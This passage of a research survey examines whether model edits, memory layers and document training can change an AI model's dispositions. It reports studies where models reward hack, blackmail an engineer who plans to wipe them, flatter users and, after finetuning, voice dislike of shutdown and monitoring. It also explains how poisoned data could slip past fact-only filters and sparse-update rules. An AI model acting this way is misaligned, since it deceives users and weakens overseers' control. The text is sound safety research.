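Ripa and Davies asked whether an editor could change a moral judgement the way it changes a fact. They wrote more than 1,200 edits, each linking an action to an unusual judgement. For example, one edit was meant to make a model complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of its usual "dishonesty". Most of the experiments used GPT-2 XL, a text predictor with no training as an assistant.

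The scores below show how often the edited judgement became the model's top prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Original prompt | New verb | Reworded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| MEMIT, 300 edits at once | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

ROME's edits still worked when "demonstrates" became "showcases" but mostly failed when "cheating" became "bending the rules during an exam". Ripa and Davies took the key from the last token of the action phrase, so a reworded action produces a different key. On a smaller set of edits, ROME did better on reworded actions in Llama-2-7B (0.47) than in GPT-2 XL (0.30).

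LoRA's lead is weak evidence for their further suggestion that models may spread moral reasoning across more of their weights than they do facts, because an edit to a fact would probably fail in the same way. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, whereas the paraphrases here replace the phrase that serves as the subject. A fairer comparison would edit a fact about the Space Needle and then ask about "the tall tower from Seattle's 1962 World's Fair".

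The edits had almost no measurable effect on judgements of other actions, with average changes in probability below 0.003 for every method. This is only limited evidence that the edits left those judgements intact, because GPT-2 XL can continue a sentence in thousands of ways and may give any particular judgement such a tiny probability that even doubling it would barely change the average. Ripa and Davies call their test limited, and they did not measure fluency or other abilities.

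These edits wrote answers rather than dispositions into the model. A model that calls cheating "creative" has learned to associate a phrase with a word. Showing that its disposition had changed would require asking an edited assistant for help with an exam and seeing whether it had become more willing to help the user cheat.

### One edit and many moral choices

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 moral scenarios. In one, the model plays a student discussing a group project, and can credit its teammates or exaggerate its own part. The researchers edited nine open models, including Llama-3-8B, towards either better or worse conduct. Some edits changed which action a model would choose, and others changed its judgement of an action.

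ROME and a restricted form of finetuning reliably changed the answer to the edited scenario. Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. The share of its answers that matched the accepted moral choice shifted across the benchmark in the direction of the edit. Judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and those about duties were harder.

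Prompting usually had less effect than changing the weights, but it was the only option for the 20 commercial models in the study, since their weights are not public. Prompts that encouraged good conduct worked much better on these models than prompts that encouraged bad conduct, which had little effect on newer models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3.

One moral edit spread here while the edits in CounterMoral did not, and the difference may be partly due to the test. Many BehaviorBench questions offer only two answers, so a small shift in probability can reverse the model's choice, whereas CounterMoral measured changes in the probability of one word among thousands. BehaviorBench questions also share much of their wording, such as "which of the following actions would you do?", which could make their keys similar enough for one edit to affect all of them. In addition, most of the models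 in BehaviorBench were assistants, which may already connect different kinds of bad conduct. Persona features in the emergent misalignment experiments suggest such a connection.

The shared format also makes some shifts ambiguous. If a harmful edit only taught the model to choose option B, accuracy would fall to 50% on questions where each letter is right half the time, without any change in the model's morals. A drop well below 50%, or a rise after an edit towards good conduct, would be much better evidence of a moral shift.

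In Llama-3-8B, the edits did little damage to other abilities. With ROME, accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8%, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose slightly. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, stayed at about 99.5%. That score is implausibly high for a model of this size told to give only a number, so the marking was probably too lenient. Huang and colleagues point out that small side effects would also make a harmful edit hard to notice.

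BehaviorBench provides better evidence of a broad disposition than CounterMoral does, because the effects of its edits reached scenarios that the edits did not mention. But its "agents" mostly answered questions about what they would do or what was right. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' self-reports can be a poor guide to the advice they give. An edited model might say it would exaggerate its part in an imaginary project and still write an honest summary of a real one.

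### Writing an expert's way of judging

A professional's way of judging proposals is somewhere between a habit and a trait, because it applies to a narrow kind of input but can't be captured in a short list of answers. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to write the judgement of nine experts into separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

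The researchers used AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that removes the part of each update that would disturb knowledge the model should keep. In this respect it is closer to sparse memory finetuning than ROME is. They edited each model with a few of one expert's scored proposals and a description of that expert's background, then tested it on proposals left out of the edit. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

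| Method | Average accuracy across the nine experts |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16.1% |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% |
| LoRA | 33.3% |

AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, but by less than five points each time. For one of the other four, LoRA scored 45.9% and AlphaEdit 20.3%. Lin, Hirota and colleagues conclude that editing suits small adjustments, while finetuning can make the model imitate an expert whose scores are far from its own.

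The comparison may slightly favour editing, because the 29.4% accuracy reported for it may combine each expert's best result. When edits were added one at a time, average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 21.7% after the first edit and peaked at only 25.4% after six.

Adding the expert's statement of their criteria to the edits lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Like Ryle's chess player, the experts may not have been able to state the rules they followed. Another possible explanation is that they described their criteria after scoring the proposals, and their views may have changed by then. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The sample may have been very small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth. But if the figure is roughly right, a model that matches an expert's scores 30% of the time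 is not far behind how often experts match their own earlier scores.

It is still unclear what the edits taught the model. Accuracy on technical validity rose from 18% to as much as 45%, while accuracy on innovativeness never passed 7%. If an expert usually gives the same score for technical validity, a model could become much more accurate just by learning to give that score. Comparing the edited model's accuracy with that of always guessing the same score would show whether it had learned to tell good proposals from bad ones.

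Lin, Hirota and colleagues did not test whether the edits damaged other abilities. Any damage may have been small with so few edits, since Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored 0.98 on unrelated questions after ten AlphaEdit updates, though only 0.56 after a thousand. Lin, Hirota and colleagues also did not test whether an expert's harshness or caution carried over beyond business proposals. The edits therefore wrote at most a scoring habit, which is more than a list of memorised scores but much narrower than a persona trait.

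## How learned facts change behaviour

A memory layer might change what a model does even if it stores only statements. Its table could hold "this assistant agrees with its users" the same way it holds a birthplace, and the rest of the model could act on it. Hwang and colleagues' edits to a model's answers about itself may have worked partly this way. Lin and colleagues have already shown that a memory layer can learn statements, so it matters a lot whether models act on them. Doing so is a form of out-of-context reasoning.

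### A chatbot that answers in German

The idea goes back to *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The test prompt named Pangolin and contained an ordinary question in English. To succeed, the model had to reply in German without first writing out any reasoning.

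Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. The model then did what the descriptions called for in at most 6% of cases. Before this training it had scored 2%, and they attributed the difference to noise in the marking. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding 50 demonstrations from each of three other chatbots, which had different tasks, raised it to 37%. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, the model did no better than before training.

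Larger models did better. With paraphrases and demonstrations, average accuracy was 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% for four sizes of GPT-3, but the averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot | Task | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Aardvark | give a country's calling code | 0% | 60% |
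| Narwhal | name the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | pick out the name in a text | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

The easiest task was to reply with the same sentence whatever the question, a single-track habit in Ryle's sense. The models never answered in German in this test, although the paper's main example is Pangolin, an assistant that does. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. In a harder test, some documents described Pangolin and others said that a company called Latent had made it, while the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. No model scored above 9% overall, but with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

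Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them, partly because they were worse at the tasks themselves, even with the description in the prompt. A test of recall alone would not have shown this difference. GPT-3 is a very old model, so its low scores are weak evidence about what current models can do.

Berglund and colleagues also found that a description can help a model form a habit later. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When prompted to review a film as Pangolin, the model earned up to one point for a positive review and ten for a review in German. It soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German, but a copy that had not been trained on Pangolin's description never learned to earn the bonus. Afterwards,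 the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

### Recognising a persona from its behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the test. They trained GPT-4o on questions and answers about three chatbots, showed it examples of one chatbot's behaviour as if they were its own earlier replies, and asked for its name. It gave the name Pangolin, the chatbot that replies in German, 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It did not identify the chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers, or Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

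They then trained GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl in seven rounds, each with a higher share of words beginning with vowels. The model already trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while an ordinary GPT-4o needed all seven. This fits the reward experiment, but the comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary model had no earlier finetuning, and Imran and colleagues note that training on the descriptions also made replies shorter. A better control would have been trained on descriptions of other chatbots. The model trained on the Axolotl descriptions also called itself Axolotl less often after the second round, while its speech was becoming more like Axolotl's, so it is unclear whether it was using the persona at all.

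### What follows from a first-person statement

Learning a statement could also change behaviour that the statement doesn't mention, if the model associates the two. *Consciousness Cluster* tested this by finetuning GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. The model then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a desire for more autonomy. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), none of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text, and the model remained cooperative on practical tasks. The shifts were smaller in two open models, and much larger when a system prompt told GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious.

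In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested a weaker association. Terry used LoRA to train two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 short answers each, teaching one to name teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

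This didn't happen. On nine preregistered questions, both copies moved away from the original model's answers, but mostly in the same way and with no clear political direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. They also became less coherent. One copy rated gay marriage 1 out of 9 and, when asked why, replied that marriage equality is a basic human right.

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, since the original model usually says it has none. That would explain why the two copies changed together. It also makes the experiment a fairly weak test of whether facts spread along associations, because such a large change could have hidden a small political change. Still, a link that people would find obvious did not produce the predicted effect.

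### Documents about an assistant

Three studies used text about AI assistants, which is closer to what a memory might learn after release.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents about Claude. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when it can, and the other as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations. The researchers trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications.

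Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly when the stakes were high. Each test question offered two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to the developers' aims or to the tested model's own.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and stories about AIs that live up to it. In one test, they gave the model text saying that an engineer was about to wipe it and was having an affair, then measured how often it tried to blackmail him.

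| Study | Bad conduct measured | Comparison model | After documents about bad conduct | After documents about good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, Claude Haiku | reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Tice and colleagues, questions matched to the documents | harmful choice | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Tice and colleagues, new questions | harmful choice | 40% | 40% | 6% |
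| Kutasov and colleagues | blackmail | 65% | not tested | 19% |

The experiment by Hu and colleagues found the smallest effects, but it is the best evidence for the indirect route because its documents made claims about Claude without showing it at work. The two sets of documents also used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference in their effects probably comes from what they claimed. However, one of the larger models didn't cheat more after reading that Claude cheats.

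They also tested flattery. A user described their politics and then asked a political question with two possible answers. After a little training in how to format answers, models trained on documents based on the claim that Claude reward hacks agreed with the user more often, and models trained on documents based on the opposite claim agreed less often. None of the claims behind the documents mentions flattery, although the documents may give it as an example. This is the closest any of these studies comes to making a model flatter people by teaching it facts.

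Most of this faded with more realistic training as an assistant. The worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, returned to roughly its normal rate, but smaller changes in reward hacking and flattery sometimes remained. This might be less reassuring for a memory that learns after release, because it would store new statements after that training had ended.

The larger effects come from documents that were closer to demonstrations. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each matched question, showing an AI in a similar situation and explaining its choice. The drop in bad choices from 40% to 6% on new questions is therefore much more convincing than the drop on matched ones. The questions were still multiple-choice, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the responsible-sounding option. After the same training as assistants,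 and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so bad descriptions don't always leave a lasting bad effect.

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might recite the constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled it better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but training on more documents may have improved both for separate reasons. The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", so they did not fully treat facts about Claude as facts about themselves.

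### Documents with a delayed effect

Documents can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged until something else brings out their effect. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters, each with two unrelated behaviours, and wrote 1,000 documents about each character. One character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

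They trained all the weights of two open models on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of web text. This training alone never produced the second behaviour. When they then used LoRA to train only the first behaviour, the second appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant answers. For example, a model that learned to explain science like a rubber duck also started telling lonely users to let their friendships go. Without the documents, the same LoRA training had no such effect. Training the models on similar behaviours, such as explaining science like Mickey Mouse, brought out the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers.

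A prompt could have the same effect as the LoRA training. The last column lists how often Qwen3.5-9B showed the second behaviour when a system prompt asked only for the first and didn't name the character.

| Character | First behaviour | Second behaviour | Second behaviour after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | prefers owls | prefers acacia trees | 56% |
| Quanquer | is fascinated by quantum physics | says it wants to conquer humanity | 47% |
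| Ducky | explains science like a rubber duck | discourages human friendships | 45% |

The links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents that connected a love of acacia trees with a love of the Korean city of Gumi and never mentioned owls. When they then trained a model to prefer owls, it named Gumi as its favourite city every time.

The documents made these links unusually plain. According to the instructions for writing them, the two preferences were a "marker" of Acaciawl, and anyone with a different favourite animal would have a different favourite tree. Ordinary text is rarely so explicit, which may be why the politics associated with Terry's sports teams did not appear. Each behaviour also had only ten test questions. Quanquer stated its goal of world conquest, but nobody tested whether it would pursue that goal at all, let alone by varying means.

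### Conditions for the effect

A learned statement changes a model's behaviour only if something connects it to the role the model is playing. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, the connection was the chatbot's name, and in Hahm and colleagues' it was one of the character's behaviours. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AI assistants, which made documents about other AIs relevant. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A fact about Pangolin should therefore have little effect on an assistant that has no reason to act as Pangolin.

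The wording also has to vary. Berglund and colleagues' trained model outperformed the untrained one with only a tenth of the descriptions paraphrased. But the content should stay the same. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models adopt false facts more readily when the documents agree with one another and state the facts clearly, and that the documents' realism matters much less.

Finally, the model must be able to do what the statement describes. GPT-3's training data already included plenty of German, and Berglund and colleagues note that an entirely new task would be harder. This condition matters less as models improve. The 9-billion-parameter model that Hahm and colleagues used is far smaller than the largest GPT-3, yet it learned whole characters from documents.

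### If only memory slots change

None of these experiments used a memory layer. They trained ordinary weights, either directly or with LoRA, so training could change both the facts stored in the model and how the model used them. Sparse memory finetuning freezes the weights that determine how the model uses stored facts.

The condition about varied wording would be easy to meet, because Lin and colleagues already teach each fact with 64 paraphrases to help the model retain it. Much the same method made GPT-3 act on the facts it had learned.

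The prompt would also have to retrieve the changed slots. If it includes the name Pangolin, the slots that respond to the end of that name could supply "answers in German", and attention in later layers could carry this to the reply. An assistant's own name is more worrying, because if every conversation starts with a system prompt that includes it, every conversation would retrieve the slots for facts about that assistant. As with the slots for chat markers, TF-IDF would probably leave these slots open to change, because a new product's name is rare in web text. A fact stored in slots that look narrow can therefore affect a very wide range of replies.

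The frozen layers would then have to turn the retrieved statement into behaviour. In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations more than doubled accuracy, perhaps because they taught GPT-3 to act on descriptions. Frozen layers could not learn this while the memory layer was being trained. Modern assistants have already been trained extensively to follow descriptions of their role, but they receive those descriptions as words, whereas a memory layer supplies a vector. Wang and colleagues' trained steering vector for risk-taking suggests that a frozen model can also act on an added vector, at least when it is added in the right place.

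Chains of facts look harder to use. Suppose one group of slots stores that Latent makes Pangolin and another stores that Pangolin speaks German. A model with a single memory layer builds its query before it has retrieved anything, so it can retrieve "Pangolin" from "Latent" but cannot use "Pangolin" to look up "German" in the same pass. The model could write "Pangolin" in its reasoning, which would send the name through the layer again. A design with three memory layers at different depths, like that of Berges and colleagues, could in principle do both lookups in one pass.

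The experiment by Hahm and colleagues would be a good way to test this. Researchers could write the Ducky documents into memory slots while keeping everything else frozen, then give the model the rubber-duck prompt. As a control, they could use documents that assign the two behaviours to different characters. If only the first model discourages friendships, a table of facts about an invented character is enough to change how an assistant treats its users. Researchers could then use the documents about owls, acacias and Gumi to test whether the effect extends to facts that the model has to chain together.

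## What restricting a memory to facts would keep out

Documents about an invented character can change how a model treats its users, so a memory that accepts only facts might still alter the model's own character. How much it would keep out depends on whether "fact-only" means that the layer can't represent anything else (an architectural restriction), that training never changes the slots ordinary text relies on (a write rule), or that someone allows only statements of fact into the training text (a content filter).

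Lin and colleagues train few slots to reduce forgetting, and make no claim about safety. The closest safety claims concern memories stored as text outside the model. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps its knowledge in a wiki, and calls keeping the wiki out of the weights a "safety commitment" because the owner can switch to a newer model with better alignment training and keep the wiki. This argument for a separate memory would hold even if the wiki contained much more than facts.

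### A layer that can represent only facts

The architectural argument has two premises: a memory layer stores only associations between keys and values, and a disposition isn't an association of that kind. If both were true, no amount of training could store a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, in a memory layer.

The second premise is wrong. Adding a single vector made Gemma prefer risky options, and a memory layer can add nearly the same vector on many inputs if many of its values contain it.

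A defender could instead make the narrower claim that some layers can't express some dispositions. For example, a phrase table such as Engram can't look up a user's mood, but it could hold a simple habit, like always answering in German.

A database of written facts comes closer to what the argument needs. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in an external database. They left the retrieved facts out of the prediction error, which reduced the training pressure to memorise them, and they describe the resulting knowledge as explicit, editable and verifiable. It would be hard to hide flattery in a database of birthplaces, but the same database could hold the sentence "this assistant agrees with its users". The protection therefore comes from somebody reading the entries, which they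 couldn't do with a memory slot that holds 1,024 unlabelled numbers.

### A rule that leaves common slots alone

A better argument is that sparse memory finetuning should be unable to write a disposition, whatever the training text contains. A disposition has to affect most conversations, so it needs slots that most conversations retrieve. Sparse memory finetuning uses TF-IDF scores to choose which slots to train, and this leaves the widely retrieved slots frozen.

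Fixed keys strengthen this argument, because changing a value leaves the model's predictions exactly the same for any text that didn't already retrieve its slot. Changing the values also can't create a new trigger, such as a key that responds to a user who wants approval, if the model didn't learn one in pretraining.

Changing one slot can also change which other slots the model retrieves, in two ways. First, Goyal et al. and Gupta et al. both put memory layers at three depths, and a changed value in the first layer alters the residual stream from which the other two build their queries. The same text can then retrieve different slots in those later layers. Second, the model's own replies become part of the text. If one changed slot makes a reply open with "What a wonderful idea", those words retrieve further slots, and the rest of the reply may follow in the same tone.

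No known experiment has tested whether a disposition can get past this rule. The three routes below are inferred from the scoring formula and from how the layer adds values, and training might not follow any of them.

### One widely used slot

TF-IDF rules out the simplest place to store a disposition, a single slot that nearly every text retrieves, because a slot that every background batch retrieves scores zero. Such a slot would also be a poor place for a strong disposition. With 32 equally weighted values per head, one value would have to change by 32 times the desired shift in the head's output.

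This block can fail, though, because the rule trains the t highest-ranked slots without requiring a minimum score. In the document experiment, t was 10,000. A 20-token message retrieves at most 20 × 128 = 2,560 slots, so training on that message alone with t at 10,000 would change nearly all of them, including one that 999 of the 1,000 background batches also use. Lin and colleagues used that setting only with much longer batches. An assistant that learns from single remarks would need a smaller t or a minimum score.

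The KL rule that Goyal and colleagues proposed would not reliably block this route even on long batches, because it can rank a common slot highly when the new text uses that slot more than usual. The protection therefore depends on the particular score, not on sparsity in general.

### Many narrow slots

Training could also spread a disposition over thousands of slots, each of which the model rarely uses on ordinary text. Suppose a model trains on flattering replies about poems, then about tax returns, then about gardens. Each batch changes slots tied to its own subject, which TF-IDF allows, and the slots for different subjects could pick up similar vectors.

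One might object that a slot for poems will mostly learn about poems. That is plausible, but the averaging inside the layer favours whatever the slots have in common. Write the change to slot i as d + eᵢ, where d is the same for every slot and eᵢ is specific to its subject. If a head retrieves n changed slots among its 32, with equal weights, its output changes by

(n/32) d + (1/32) Σ eᵢ

The first part grows in proportion to n. If the eᵢ point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the second part typically grows only with the square root of n. Let d have length 1 and each eᵢ length 3, so that every slot is mostly about its own subject:

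| Changed slots among the 32 | Length of the shared part | Typical length of the specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

With more than nine changed slots, the shared push is the larger part, even though no single slot looks much like a store of flattery. The example often makes the disposition look stronger than it would be in practice, because slots that a text retrieves together often concern the same subject, so their specific parts cancel less.

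*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives a similar formula for successive rounds of training. If every round shifts the model's internal state in the same direction, the total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the directions are unrelated, it grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and opposite shifts cancel. A hundred equal shifts would therefore total 100 times one shift in the first case and 10 times in the second.

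In Wu's experiment, the shifts mostly cancelled out. Wu trained the phrase table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on word inflection in seven languages, one after another, including Navajo and Amharic. On general maths problems, the model's final internal state had moved by 25% after the first language and 26% after all seven. With LoRA adapters, the figure after seven languages was 64% or 97%, depending on whether each language had its own adapter.

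This is reassuring for a memory that learns unrelated things, but much less so for one that might learn a disposition. Learning to inflect Navajo and then Amharic is unlikely to push the model in a consistent direction on a maths problem, whereas users who keep rewarding flattery would push it the same way every time.

The write rule still limits how far flattery can spread. A value changed by poems has no direct effect on a question about plumbing unless the question retrieves its slot, so the model might flatter users about their poems but still answer plumbing questions candidly. The training data would have to cover a large share of subjects to produce flattery everywhere. But a personal assistant learns from one user's conversations and would need to learn flattery only on the subjects that user brings up, so many narrow changes could affect that user as broadly as a real disposition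 would.

Researchers could test this route by training one table on flattering replies and another on candid replies to the same messages, with the same limit on slots per step. They could then test both tables on subjects missing from the training data, and should also count how many changed slots each test message retrieves. If the effects of the narrow slots add up, flattery should rise with that count.

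### Slots used mainly in conversation

Every conversation with an assistant uses the slots that respond to chat markers, but those slots would look rarely used in the web text that Lin and colleagues took as background. The same may be true of slots for the way an assistant usually opens a reply.

This depends on the background corpus. The table below shows the log factor, the part of the score that measures rarity, for four hypothetical slots and 1,000 background batches. For each kind of text, a slot appears in either every batch or none.

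| What the slot responds to | Web text | Half web text, half dialogue | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new name | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Common grammar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat markers | 6.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia-style prose | 0 | 0.7 | 6.9 |

A background of pure dialogue would protect the slots that respond to chat markers from updates, but it would expose slots that only web text uses, so the model might forget more of what it learned in pretraining. A mixture of dialogue and web text would protect the marker slots less well. Suppose a training batch has 64 short conversations with ten marker tokens each, and one slot responds to all of them. That slot gets 640 retrievals, and with a weight of 0.69 it scores about 440. A slot for a new name with 60 retrievals and a weight of 6.9 scores about 415, so the marker slot still ranks higher.

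A simple remedy would be to score each slot separately against web text and dialogue and use the lower score. The marker slot and the encyclopedia slot would both get zero, and the slot for the new name would remain trainable.

Gupta and colleagues already use dialogue as their background corpus, with 2,000 single examples from OpenAssistant. If those examples include the chat markers, TF-IDF should leave the marker slots frozen. But they chose this corpus for an experiment on medical exam questions, and didn't compare it with web text or test whether the assistant's manner changed.

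Even a dialogue corpus would leave some slots open to training. Suppose a slot is retrieved when a user wants approval, which happens in 2% of conversations. In a background of 2,000 single conversations, about 40 would use the slot, so its log factor would be 3.9, more than half the maximum. If the background instead had 1,000 batches of 64 conversations, about 725 batches would contain at least one such user, and the factor would fall to 0.3. The kind of conversation is the same in both cases, so the size of the background batches could decide whether training can reach a conditional disposition. A small sample can also miss a slot entirely. Goyal and colleagues used at most 200 single examples, and about 13% of samples that size would miss a slot that appears in 1% of conversations.

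The experiment on seven languages is the closest to evidence for this third route. Wu put every example in the same chat format, so each new language rewrote the table rows for that format. Seven layers after the table, the model's internal state had moved by 31% on inputs from languages it had already learned, compared with 4% on general maths problems. Wu attributes the difference to shared rows, particularly those for the chat format, and suggests keeping them fixed or giving each task its own rows.

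The maths problems were raw text without any chat format, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary conversations would have changed. A developer who relied on them could miss a shift that affected every reply. But the parallel with memory layers is loose, because a phrase table has no learned keys and this one had no rule to protect common rows.

### A filter that admits only factual text

A content filter controls the text the model trains on, without changing the layer or the training rule. The argument for it is that a model can't learn flattery from text that contains none. The premises are that a checker can recognise factual text and that factual text doesn't teach dispositions.

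The experiments with documents about Claude and Pangolin count against the second premise because they show that a description of an assistant can change how the assistant acts. A stricter filter could reject every statement about AI systems, but it would also reject useful facts, such as which languages a product supports, and would still admit facts about people. "Maya likes encouraging feedback" may be true, but a model that acts on it whenever Maya shows it her work will praise work that needs correction.

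A selection of facts can also be harmful even when each fact is harmless. A memory that holds all of a user's successes and none of their mistakes contains only facts, but it makes the user seem to need less correction than they do. A filter that reads one statement at a time would not catch this. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a similar problem with deliberate attacks. When a customer finetunes a model today, a filter can examine the whole dataset at once, but an attacker could feed harmful data to a continually learning model one piece at a time.

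It also mentions subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text, even when the text has no visible connection to the trait. The effect seems to require both models to have the same starting weights, as they would if an assistant wrote its own paraphrases of each new fact. An assistant that tends to flatter might then pass on some of that tendency through 64 accurate sentences about a cat. Nobody has shown this in a memory layer, but checking the content of the sentences would not prevent it.

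The first premise leaves open who decides what counts as a fact. OpenAI treats "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, but another company could classify it as a fact and admit it to the memory. The company that runs the assistant has an incentive to call preferences facts, because doing so lets it personalise more. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, discuss a related conflict over the risks a deployed system may take. They argue that the operator should not set the limits alone, and should at least publish them with reasons so that others can object. It would be sensible to treat a definition of "fact" the same way.

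### A memory that takes instructions

A memory could also apply the filter as it learns. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) built a neural memory that lets users specify in plain language what to store. They started from MemoryLLM, a version of Llama 3 that saves 256 vectors per layer for each document and reads some of them back when it answers questions. They finetuned it to take an instruction with each document, such as to learn only the facts about one topic.

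In one test, each document listed three to eight false facts in a particular format. The instruction was to learn only one category of fact, to copy only the format, or to learn every category except one and refuse questions about that one. The test used categories that had not appeared in the training instructions.

| Behaviour | MemoryLLM | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the new answer for facts it should learn | 81.8% | 95.8% |
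| Kept the true answer for facts it should ignore | 19.2% | 77.4% |
| Used the new format when told to | 0% | 67.4% |
| Refused the questions it should refuse | under 1% | 98.1% |

A single memory therefore held facts, a formatting habit and a refusal habit, which is further evidence against the architectural argument. However, the memory isn't a table of slots with fixed keys, and Bennett and colleagues finetuned the model to both read from it and write to it.

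The test also gives some support to the content filter. When told to ignore a document's formatting, the model never adopted it, even though it could learn formats when told to. When told to ignore a document's facts, the model gave the true answer 77.4% of the time. It managed only 81.1% on related facts that no document had changed, so much of the shortfall may be things the model didn't know rather than false facts that got through.

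The results on preferences are more convincing. Bennett and colleagues gave the model conversations in which a user expressed several preferences, and told it to remember only those on one topic. On four-way multiple-choice questions, it picked the answer that matched the user's preference 93.6% of the time when it should have learned that preference, and 6.1% of the time when it should have ignored it. The memory changed the model's answer on 18.6% of the questions about ignored preferences. About a third of those changes were to the answer that matched the ignored preference, as expected by chance with three other options. The 6.1% therefore looks like random disturbance. A model finetuned to read the conversations and instructions in its prompt did worse, and 60% of its changes were to the answer that matched the preference it should have ignored.

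The selection seems to happen when the model writes to the memory. Bennett and colleagues trained another version that could improve only how it read the memory, and it lost nearly all the gains. Selecting during writing is useful for safety, because a preference that is stored but unused could resurface later.

Nobody has used such a memory to separate facts from character. A suitable test would give a model conversations full of flattery, instruct it to learn only facts about the user, and then measure how often it agrees inappropriately on new subjects. Formatting is easy to tell apart from facts, but flattery is harder because it often comes as a claim, such as "your plan is excellent".

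An instruction also leaves the decision about facts to whoever writes it. Bennett and colleagues say this could be a user, a designer, a standing policy or an automated component. In one experiment, a separate language model wrote the instruction from the conversation alone, and their system still had the best overall score. They leave open what should happen when instructions are vague or conflict.

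The main example shows that admitting only facts can be the wrong choice. A medical practice wants an assistant to learn from years of calls between nurses and patients when to pass a patient to a doctor, but not to learn the outdated medical protocols in those calls. A fact-only filter would keep the protocols and discard the judgement about when to involve a doctor.

### Finding and undoing a change

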